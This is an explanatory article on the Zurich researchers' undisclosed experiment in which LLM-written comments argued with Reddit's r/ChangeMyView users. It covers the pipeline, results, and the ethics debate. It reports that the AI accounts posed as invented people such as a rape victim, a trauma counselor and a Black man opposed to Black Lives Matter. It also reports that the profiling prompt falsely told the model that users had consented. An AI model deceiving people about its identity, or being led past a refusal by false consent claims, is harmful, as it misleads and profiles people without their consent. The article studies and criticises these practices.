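# The University of Zurich AI persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

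## How the experiment worked and how it became public

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write text in response to instructions, to compose comments. They posted these from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, without telling users or moderators, and counted how often a comment changed someone's mind. Many of the comments used an invented identity. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. After protests and a legal threat from Reddit, the researchers, who have not been publicly identified, decided within days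 not to publish.

### The forum and the delta

CMV started in 2013 and had almost four million members at the time of the experiment. A user, called the original poster, starts a discussion by stating a view and giving reasons for it, and must begin answering replies within three hours. Direct replies to the opening post must dispute at least part of the view. Further down the thread, users may agree with the poster or argue among themselves. The original poster awards a delta (∆) to a comment that shifts their view, and users collect deltas as a public mark of skill.

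A poster can award a delta without fully changing their mind. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, gives an example from a thread in which the original poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter objected that paying physics teachers more would cause resentment among English teachers. The poster awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which falls short of abandoning the proposal. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of an older archive of the forum's discussions, distinguishes full reversals, modified views, and mere concessions that the other side has made good points, all of which can earn a delta.

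The moderators do not allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots. In their announcement of the experiment (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025), they wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

### What the researchers wanted to find out

Earlier experiments had found that LLMs could match human persuaders and sometimes beat them. Many of those experiments relied on paid online participants who knew they were being observed, and the researchers doubted how far such results carry over to ordinary life. They therefore chose a field experiment, which takes place in an everyday setting. After the disclosure, they defended this reasoning on Reddit. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes their argument that a study with consent cannot reproduce the behavior of people who are "unaware of persuasive attempts", as they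 would be if a malicious actor targeted them.

CMV suited this purpose because people go there asking for counterarguments, a point the researchers stressed when they called it "an ethical scenario". Experimenters can also use deltas to measure whether a comment worked, without sending out a questionnaire.

### From a new post to an AI comment

The researchers laid out their procedure in the draft paper as a sequence of six steps, most of which ran on LLMs.

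Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, first checked each new post with the help of web search. It screened out posts that required knowledge from after December 2023, the earliest date at which training data ended for any model in the study. This would have excluded posts about that week's news, so the experiment leaned toward topics a model could argue about without knowing recent events.

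Next, software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. It first grouped the posts by topic and readability, so that no condition would get, say, most of the posts about politics. In the Generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the Personalization condition, they also received a profile of the original poster. The Community Aligned condition used a model the researchers had trained further on comments that earned deltas before the experiment, so that its replies would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

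The third step applied only to Personalization. An LLM inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media published the prompt for this step in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. For most traits the model had to choose from a short list, with six brackets for age and three labels for politics (progressive, conservative or centrist). Location was free text, and "unknown" was always an option. The prompt directed the model to clues such as regional slang, references to parenting or retirement, and the other forums the person visited. The resulting profile was coarse, but it drew on material that people had written for other purposes, often in other parts of Reddit.

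The system then generated 16 candidate replies to each post. For the Generic and Personalization conditions, the researchers used a combination of three 2024 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Community Aligned replies all came from the specially trained version of GPT-4o.

Another LLM judged the 16 candidate replies in a single-elimination tournament, comparing them in pairs and advancing the winners, for a total of 15 comparisons over four rounds. The reply posted to the forum was therefore the one this LLM judged best of 16, so a single ordinary chatbot answer would be a poor guide to its quality.

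Finally, a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay. The researchers drew the delay from a bell curve centered on about 15 minutes, with a minimum of 10 minutes and a maximum of three hours. They do not explain the delay in the draft paper, but a 200-word reply that arrived within seconds would presumably have revealed that a machine wrote it.

A researcher reviewed comments near the end of the process, but the team's accounts differ on how many. In the draft paper, the researchers state that one of them reviewed "all generated comments" for harmful or unethical content. Taken literally, that would mean reading some 17,000 candidate replies. They told the moderators only that they had checked each comment they posted, which is more plausible. They also told users that a researcher had posted each comment by hand, according to a copy of a 404 Media report on the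 website Administrata. By either account, a member of the team read every published comment before it went out, including the ones that later caused the most anger.

### Invented people

Those were mostly comments with a persona, an invented identity or life story. In the examples the moderators listed in their announcement, one AI account posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another comment came from a supposed patient who had received substandard care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* adds a worker at a domestic violence shelter who had "seen firsthand" the damage done by talk that pits men against women. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*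 also describes a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, and supposed doctors, lawyers and veterans.

Some of the invented identities were elaborate. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, highlighted one from a discussion that touched on immigration. The account posed as a center-right man with a Hispanic wife and described the fictional family's voting habits, her parents' arrival from El Salvador and the immigration status of several relatives.

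The researchers had given the models permission to do this. They had preregistered the study by filing a plan with a public registry, including prompts they intended to use. Willison reproduces a passage that Raphael Wimmer found there. It permitted any persuasive strategy except deception and lying "about facts and real events", but also said the model was "allowed to make up a persona" and share details of past experiences. The researchers evidently meant to separate lies about the world from lies about the speaker. This distinction is hard to maintain on a debate forum, because someone who reports what they have seen at a domestic violence shelter is offering evidence about domestic violence, and that evidence is false if they never worked there.

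The profiling prompt also told the model that the users had given informed consent, which they had not.

The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities belonged to the Personalization condition seems doubtful, because the passage Willison quotes instructs the model to adapt to the tone of the other person's opinion and doesn't mention age, ethnicity or any other inferred trait. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the comments either. Reddit later authorized the moderators to release an archive of them, but *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) points out that the archive doesn't label them by model or condition.

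Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to estimate how common such claims were. They had an LLM code each of its 1,532 comments and checked samples of the coding by hand. In 657 comments, or 43 percent, the AI account claimed a demographic, professional or experiential identity in the first person. A separate count found appeals to personal experience in 65 percent of comments, probably because an anecdote can describe an experience without naming an identity. The accounts cited formal training or professional expertise in only 4 percent of comments, so the counselor and the lawyer were less typical than the press coverage might suggest.

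### Disclosure

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, describing their message as a disclosure step in a study that their university's review board had approved. They said they had used multiple accounts over the previous few months and had concealed the use of AI because disclosing it would have made the study unfeasible. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. They included the draft paper and two lists of accounts, one of those still active and one of those Reddit had already removed.

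The forum's users did not learn of the experiment for almost six weeks. The moderators first filed an ethics complaint with the university, and they later explained that they had waited to give it time to respond. Its answer did not satisfy them, and they went public in a post early on Saturday, 26 April. The post described the experiment, gave examples of the personas, summarized the complaint and the university's reply, and named 13 AI accounts. The moderators locked the comments from those accounts but left them up so that people could read them in context. They also lifted the usual comment rules for the thread, since some users worried that calling an account fake might break one. They knew the principal investigator's name but withheld it at the researchers' request.

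This post was the first notice to people who had argued with the AI accounts that they had taken part in a study. 404 Media reported that the researchers had informed neither them nor Reddit's administrators. The researchers had promised in their draft paper to disclose the experiment to the community once it was over. Debriefing normally means telling participants afterwards that they were studied, why, and what they can do about their data. Here the moderators did much of the debriefing, in a public announcement that participants might not see.

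The thread drew about 1,500 comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers answered some of them through an account the moderators had vetted. On Monday, 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company was preparing formal legal demands and had banned all the accounts involved. By Wednesday the university had confirmed that the researchers would not publish.

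The experiment had already ended when users and moderators objected, so the protests stopped its publication rather than the experiment itself. The researchers used the past tense when they first wrote to the moderators, and The Decoder also reports that this contact came after data collection had ended. Some accounts nevertheless give the impression that the outcry stopped the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that it was "halted following ethical backlash", but in the body of the same paper they state that it had already concluded when the objections came. The draft paper describes the experiment as "still ongoing", but the same paragraph gives November 2024 to March 2025 as the period under evaluation, so the researchers most likely wrote it shortly before they finished.

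### How many accounts, comments and posts

Published figures for the size of the experiment differ, but some of the differences are easy to explain. The researchers created 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their comments from other users without shutting the accounts out of the site. Ho reports that the researchers told users this happened within the first two weeks. The researchers attributed the bans to Reddit's automated spam filters. Such filters can flag an account for how it behaves, so the bans do not show that Reddit had recognized the text as AI-written. That left 13 accounts, which matches the moderators' list. The released archive contains comments from 33 accounts, so it must include some of the banned ones, and other users may never have seen some of those comments.

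The researchers reported a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The figure of about 1,700 in several news reports is evidently the same comment total, rounded. Over four months, that averages roughly 15 comments a day, which agrees with the researchers' own estimate of 10 to 15 if the estimate covers all the accounts together. They called the volume negligible compared with the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments, and it was negligible as a share of traffic, at about 0.2 percent.

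The archive has 251 fewer comments than the researchers' total. Hundreds of the AI comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the disclosure, according to the report copied on Administrata. This may explain the gap. The archive is also slightly too broad, because it includes comments from five Reddit forums, not only CMV.

The number of posts is harder to reconcile. In the draft paper, the researchers report commenting on 1,061 unique posts, but Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,515 separate threads for the archive's 1,532 comments. That is almost exactly one comment per thread, which suggests that repeat comments in the same discussions don't explain the gap between 1,061 posts and 1,783 comments. If their count is right, the AI accounts entered several hundred more discussions than the draft paper covers. The researchers may have left out comments from the shadow-banned accounts or written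 up the data before the last weeks were in, but they have confirmed neither explanation.

They then removed every post that had since been deleted, reducing the total from 1,061 to 478. The persuasive rates in the draft paper are based on those 478 posts, fewer than half of the posts the researchers report commenting on.

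## What the results show about AI persuasion

In their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers concluded that LLMs had surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". Their evidence was the persuasive rate, the share of comments that received a delta. For the human baseline, they counted only direct replies to an original post and credited a reply with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion beneath it.

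| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | n/a | n/a |

The confidence intervals show the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. The researchers apparently got "between three and six times" from rounded figures, since the unrounded ratios are 3.3 and 6.7.

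To calculate the percentiles, the researchers computed a persuasive rate for each user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts were users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The Personalization comments had a higher persuasive rate than about 98% of experts.

The researchers added that this performance was approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They cite *Levels of AGI* (2023), in which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI systems against skilled adults. A Competent system at least matches the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system beats everyone. Morris and colleagues expect many concerns about existential risk to arise at the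 top two levels of general AI, which can handle a wide range of tasks. They grade narrow systems separately, and rate the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuosos. A system near the 99th percentile at winning deltas belongs in the same narrow category, so its rank alone is not evidence of existential risk.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to connect persuasion with such risks, which is that an AI system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it. Deltas on a debate forum are a poor test of whether an AI could do this.

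### The comparison with human commenters

Software randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, so a difference between those conditions reflects either the conditions themselves or chance. The widely reported comparison between AI and human commenters is observational because nobody randomly assigned posts to one group or the other. The AI and human comments may have differed in many ways besides who wrote them.

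Effort is an obvious difference between the AI comments and the human baseline. Each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives in a tournament, and the median comment in the released archive was 226 words long, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. The human baseline includes direct replies of every kind, presumably many of them typed in a minute. Ranking the AI conditions against experts partly addresses this problem, but users with good records don't necessarily try hard every time.

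The choice of posts may also have affected the comparison with human users. The AI accounts skipped posts that required recent knowledge, while human users could reply to any post. The researchers don't say whether they calculated the human baseline from the same posts that the AI accounts answered.

Speed may also have helped the AI accounts. They typically replied about 15 minutes after a post went up, and an early commenter gets the first chance to raise an obvious objection. A poster who has already conceded a point may not reward later commenters who make it. The researchers anticipated this criticism and reported that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, and that the results were consistent across topics and readability levels. This is a reasonable reply, but they published no figures for these checks, so readers cannot tell how much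 of the gap remained.

After the disclosure, some users also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to humans, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. The researchers had shown that an AI account could pass for an ordinary user, and they had no obvious way to rule out that other AI accounts were doing the same.

The delta is a limited measure of persuasion. It records a public concession, often a partial one, in a conversation that the poster started in order to hear objections. The researchers didn't ask posters what they believed a week or a month later. The persuasive rate also covers only original posters, not the much larger number of people who read a thread without taking part.

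### Deleted posts and the 137 deltas

The headline rates leave out the 583 posts that had since been deleted. On CMV, deletions seem likely to be related to persuasion, so leaving those posts out could bias the rates as well as make them less precise. Some posts may have been removed because the poster missed the forum's deadline for answering replies, and posters who don't reply award no deltas. Excluding such posts would raise the AI's measured persuasion rate. It would also raise the human rate if the researchers excluded deleted posts from the baseline, but they don't say whether they did.

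A rough check using the overall totals, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, gives 7.7 percent, about half the average of the three headline rates. The two figures measure different things, since the headline rates are based on 478 surviving posts, while the total covers every comment, including any follow-ups in the same thread and comments on posts that later disappeared. The total may also include comments from the shadow-banned accounts, which original posters could not have seen or rewarded.

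If the three conditions were about the same size, the headline rates imply roughly 70 deltas across the 478 posts. That leaves about 67 deltas for the remaining comments, of which there were up to 1,305, for a rate of perhaps 5 percent or somewhat more. The comments missing from the analysis apparently did much worse than the ones the researchers kept.

Even so, the 7.7 percent from the cruder count is nearly three times the human baseline, just below the range the researchers gave for the AI advantage. A skeptic would have to argue instead that the comparison is observational and the human figure is the wrong baseline.

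### Profiling and imitation

Inferring people's traits from their posting histories, the part of the experiment that most alarmed many users, produced no measurable benefit. The Personalization condition beat Generic by 1.2 percentage points, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. But with around 160 posts in each condition, the test was too weak to rule out a useful gain. A rough calculation puts the true effect of profiling between 7 points worse than Generic and nearly 10 points better.

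Larger studies don't all agree on how much personalization helps. Jaidka and Ahmed describe a randomized trial by Salvi and colleagues in which a personalized LLM changed debate opponents' attitudes more than humans did, though its advantage was smaller without personal information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which involved many of the researchers on the Hackenburg team, tested 19 language models on tens of thousands of British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), models that packed more facts into their replies persuaded people better, while tailoring replies to attitudes and demographics did little. The 2025 study is the better guide because of its size, and its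 results make the near-tie on CMV unsurprising.

In the Zurich experiment's clearest randomized result, which the researchers barely discuss, the Community Aligned model did about half as well as the other two conditions. The researchers had trained it on comments that had earned deltas, but training the model to sound like a successful CMV commenter seems not to have helped, and may have hurt. However, the Community Aligned replies all came from a version of GPT-4o, while the other conditions drew on three models, so the training may not be the cause. Either way, matching the forum's style was evidently not what made the AI comments effective.

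### What the comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to code the released comments for invented identities. They also had it mark whether each comment agreed or disagreed with the other person, what kind of authority it invoked, and whether it relied on common errors of reasoning, such as treating a vivid case as evidence that something happens often.

The accounts appealed to outside sources such as laws, research and reports in 74.8 percent of comments, but claimed an identity in only 42.9 percent. They disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93.3 percent and conceded something in 72.6 percent, so at least 65 percent of comments did both. The typical AI comment seems to have granted one point, disputed another and cited something in support, often with a personal story.

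The reliability of the coding varies. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 comments for identity claims and found no systematic errors. Two people checked 400 examples of the reasoning errors and mostly agreed with the model, but the same examples had helped to improve its instructions, which inflates the agreement. Jaidka and Ahmed relied on earlier validation of the scheme for the authority categories, and so for the 74.8 percent figure. They also didn't check whether the sources were real or the facts correct. Their abstract overstates how common confirmation bias was. It lists confirmation bias first among the especially common errors, but their own counts place it fifth of eight, at 24.4 percent.

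Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the AI accounts reversed the normal pattern of argument on CMV. In earlier studies of human counterarguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The contrast is plausible, but it is drawn from different threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed name a comparison within the same threads as a priority for future work. Their analysis describes what the AI accounts did but doesn't link any feature to deltas, so it leaves open whether the invented lives, the citations or something else changed people's minds.

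Other experiments suggest that citations helped make the AI's comments persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined how conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points on average, much less than in any other version of the experiment. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. Neither did telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points.

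### Stronger evidence that AI can out-argue people

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI or a human persuader, a comparison the Zurich experiment lacked. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. All participants gave informed consent, though the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

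The AI systems beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. In the final experiment, an AI increased donations to Save the Children over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, though participants could donate at most a £1 bonus.

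Much of the AI systems' advantage came from the volume of text they produced. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

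This doesn't fit CMV well. Human commenters there have no time limit and can spend an evening writing a long, well-sourced reply. The forum should therefore suit people better than a live chat does, yet the AI comments outperformed human ones by a wide margin. Perhaps most human commenters don't use the time they have. The AI accounts mostly left a single comment per thread. Simon reports that conversations in the *Levers* study were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static messages, so an AI that kept arguing might have earned more deltas.

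The models have also improved since the Zurich experiment, which used systems from 2024. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier models were no more persuasive than campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

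The effects fade, however. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect was no longer detectable. There is no reason to think that the changes of opinion that earned deltas last longer.

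### Whether it works outside experiments

People who join a persuasion experiment have already agreed to pay attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

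Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation came last, so its effect presumably had less time to fade, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla doesn't specify in the abstract what participants knew or had agreed to, so the study's stealth persuasion may not be comparable to the Zurich researchers' secrecy.

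The two experiments also differed in what was concealed. On CMV, the researchers hid that an AI was writing the comments, but everyone knew the comments were meant to persuade, since that is the forum's purpose. Kalla's chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade. Original posters on CMV had asked for attempts to persuade them, which undercuts the Zurich researchers' argument that they needed to study people "unaware of persuasive attempts". In this respect, the posters were more like the people in Kalla's open conversation than the targets of a covert campaign.

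Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues more generally that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites a supporting estimate by Chen and colleagues, who calculate that LLMs cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the cost of reaching people is included. This is a modest saving over traditional campaigning, which costs $100 per persuaded voter.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other factors affect elections and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking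 with an AI. A campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message provides better evidence. Only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli also points to five covert influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject, none of which gained much of a real audience. But operations that get caught may be less effective than average. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists more recent uses of AI for influence, including extremist recruitment, but cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

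The Zurich experiment falls between these positions. Its original posters had invited argument, so the AI accounts skipped the step that Simon and Tadepalli consider hardest. But the posters weren't paid to read the AI comments, which had to compete with human replies for their attention, and this made the experiment a harder test than a paid survey.

CMV users never raised concerns that the experiment's comments were AI-written, which the researchers saw as a warning about networks of AI accounts. But the users' silence is hard to interpret, because some feared that calling an account fake would break the forum's rules, and Reddit's filters had hidden most of the experiment's accounts.

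## Whether the researchers were justified in acting without consent

The researchers counted changes of mind among Reddit users who had not agreed to be in a study. Scientists normally need informed consent, meaning that participants agree to take part after learning what a study involves and what its risks are. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* traces this requirement to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials over Nazi experiments on prisoners, and to the Belmont Report of 1978, a response to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But ethics committees sometimes allow researchers to mislead participants or leave them uninformed, and the Zurich researchers claimed, in effect, that their study qualified for such an exception.

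### The case for going ahead

In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers warned that malicious actors could use LLMs to sway public opinion or interfere in elections, and they urged platforms to develop better ways to detect AI accounts. Because of this threat, they wanted to study people who didn't know about the experiment. According to Ho, the researchers also said the university's ethics committee had accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical, although the university says the committee advised them to inform participants as much as possible.

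The researchers also believed the intrusion was small, because CMV users ask for counterarguments and a member of the team checked the comments for harm. The Decoder reports that they said their profiling used only broad attributes and protected privacy with a two-step process. Presumably this means the models writing the replies received the inferred profile but not the posting history.

The university's faculty ethics commission gave the researchers some support after the experiment, when it told the CMV Mod Team in answer to their complaint that the project's insights were important and its risks, including trauma, were minimal. But the commission was explaining why it thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Someone could agree that the researchers should publish data they already had and still think they should never have collected it.

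The public defense of the study came mostly from the researchers. An anonymous commenter on Retraction Watch's report suggested two other arguments that might have persuaded an ethics committee. One was that manipulation by LLMs may already be doing so much damage that the need to understand it outweighs the need for consent. The other was that CMV may already have been so full of automated manipulation that the study made things no worse. If the second were true, it would undermine the study's results, because bots might have written some of the comments in the human baseline and awarded some of the deltas.

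The researchers softened their position as the criticism grew. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes a "full and deeply felt apology", in which they regretted the discomfort the study may have caused. Alabama Public Radio (2025) reports that they promised not to do it again.

### What the critics objected to

The moderators' first complaint was that nobody had asked them. They also objected to the invented identities and to the profiling, which they said original posters "did not sign up for". These objections are a good answer to the claim that CMV was an ethical setting because its users want to be challenged. Someone who asks for counterarguments has agreed to be argued with, but not to have a model search their last 100 posts for signs of their ethnicity, or to hear from a model posing as a rape survivor. One moderator told Retraction Watch that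 the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

The moderators were not hostile to research, and they pointed to earlier studies in which the forum had taken part. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but he also thought that the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenge AI poses.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, argued in comments quoted by Retraction Watch that manipulating an online community through deception and without consent is not low-risk, and that the forum's reaction showed the study had done harm. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, was more concerned about the forum itself, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if people can't trust that they are arguing with other people.

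This trust may well have been misplaced already, as a defender could argue, since AI accounts were coming to forums like CMV with or without a study. But as Trott points out, researchers who think it wrong for others to pose as Black men or abuse victims online need some justification for doing it themselves beyond the fact that it already happens.

The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, as saying that researchers should hold themselves to higher standards at a time when people criticize technology companies for disregarding autonomy. Matt Hodgkinson, of the Directory of Open Access Journals, accepted that deception can be legitimate in research but doubted that it was reasonable here. He found it ironic that the researchers had told the profiling model that users had consented, and asked, "Do chatbots have better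 ethics than universities?" The researchers evidently expected that the model might refuse to profile people without their consent, so they can hardly have overlooked the objection.

Trott also sees a tension between the researchers' justification for the study, that AI persuasion is dangerous, and their claim that their own AI persuasion did little harm. They could answer that the danger depends on the scale and on the aims of whoever runs the accounts, and that a few comments a day about pit bulls or housing are not an influence campaign. This answer seems right for most of the comments, but it does little to excuse the ones written in the voices of invented victims.

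Not all critics think consent is the main issue. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, Munger draws on nearly a decade of running digital field experiments to propose a simpler test, that an experiment is ethical if what researchers do to people in it is ethical. A project that tries to reduce racist harassment would pass. Munger thinks the Zurich experiment fails because it fabricated life stories and cynically used a forum built for good-faith discussion. By contrast, according to the University of Lucerne's *Tagesanzeiger* (2025), the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger insists that researchers must fully inform people in advance, a standard no covert experiment could meet.

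### Hurst's conditions

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, takes a position between these two. In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, she says an ethics committee should let researchers proceed without consent only if the risk is no greater than people face in daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the expected knowledge is worth the loss of consent. She adds that participants should learn about the study as soon as possible afterwards and be able to withdraw their data, and that researchers who study a community also need permission from whoever has authority over it.

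Most of these conditions are standard. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists similar ones from US federal rules, which allow a waiver of consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

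#### Everyday risk

Hurst says that an AI comment could have made a CMV user feel humiliated or triggered distress. Hurst thinks the fake trauma counselor probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. The faculty commission considered the risks minimal.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as everyday life. On a forum where people argue about rape and domestic violence, strangers bring up their own experiences, and some presumably make them up. One more invented story may add little to the risk users already face. This is probably the best argument for the commission's view, but it is weakest for the people most at risk. A real survivor who replied to the AI account that claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape would have been confiding in a program meant to win an argument.

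The researchers relied on human review to prevent harm, but their preregistered plan was less strict than their later assurances. Munger quotes a passage from the plan that allowed a team member to review each comment "before or shortly after its publication", so a harmful comment could have appeared before anyone checked it. The same passage required reviewers to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated, so the review also protected the experiment's secrecy.

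The team's standard for harm also seems to have been narrow. The researchers said that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). Yet the same article describes a comment arguing that the theory of a "controlled demolition" on 9/11 had some merit, and the moderators found one that blamed members of a religious group for hundreds of deaths. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, invented identities were far too common for a reviewer to have missed, so the team must have considered them acceptable.

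Neither side has measured the harm. The researchers counted deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, but did not measure distress. The critics rely mainly on how people reacted once they learned of the study. Even if the disclosure caused that reaction rather than the experiment itself, the researchers should have counted it among the risks, because they had always planned to tell the forum.

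#### Alternatives and OpenAI's offline test

The moderators' main example of a better method came from OpenAI, which had recently used CMV discussions to test how persuasive its models were. OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy of the forum's data, so its models' arguments never appeared in a live thread. Alpert and Adams (2025) write in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the company recruited testers to evaluate posts. The people who judged the arguments therefore knew they were doing so.

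A test like this can show whether readers find AI arguments more persuasive than human ones, but not whether the original poster, who holds the view and has just defended it in public, would have changed their mind. It also can't show how an AI comment fares among competing replies in a live discussion, or whether an AI account can pass for a person over several months. Munger calls the Zurich study the same experiment as OpenAI's except that it took place in the field, and attributes any difference in results to the participants' belief that they were talking to humans. Munger intends this as a criticism, but the effect of that belief is a large part of what the researchers wanted to study.

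Researchers can come closer to the conditions of an undisclosed experiment while still getting consent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants agreed to take part and learned only at the end whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* recruited people who had agreed in advance to deceptive studies, then told some of them that the AI was human. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the AI had a hidden incentive to steer participants, who consented beforehand and received a full explanation afterwards.

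In all of these designs, participants still know that they are in a study, which is the limitation the Zurich researchers complained about. That awareness may fade over a trial as long as Kalla's eight weeks. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers whose work Swissinfo cites, accept that researchers may have to disguise the purpose of a study but think they should tell participants at the outset that they are taking part in research.

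Whether the experiment meets this condition therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the research question. Many researchers have tested, with participants' consent, whether LLMs argue better than people, but asking for consent would probably make it impossible to measure how often unsuspecting users of a real forum award deltas to an AI. Trott concedes that a realistic version would be very hard to run with consent, but says this doesn't make the experiment worth running.

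Sen and colleagues compare online experiments that expose people to something harmful with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Under the guidelines for challenge studies, researchers should document failed attempts to use other methods, and Sen and colleagues suggest the same practice for these online experiments. The Zurich researchers listed the weaknesses of earlier experiments in their draft paper but did not report trying to run their own experiment with consent.

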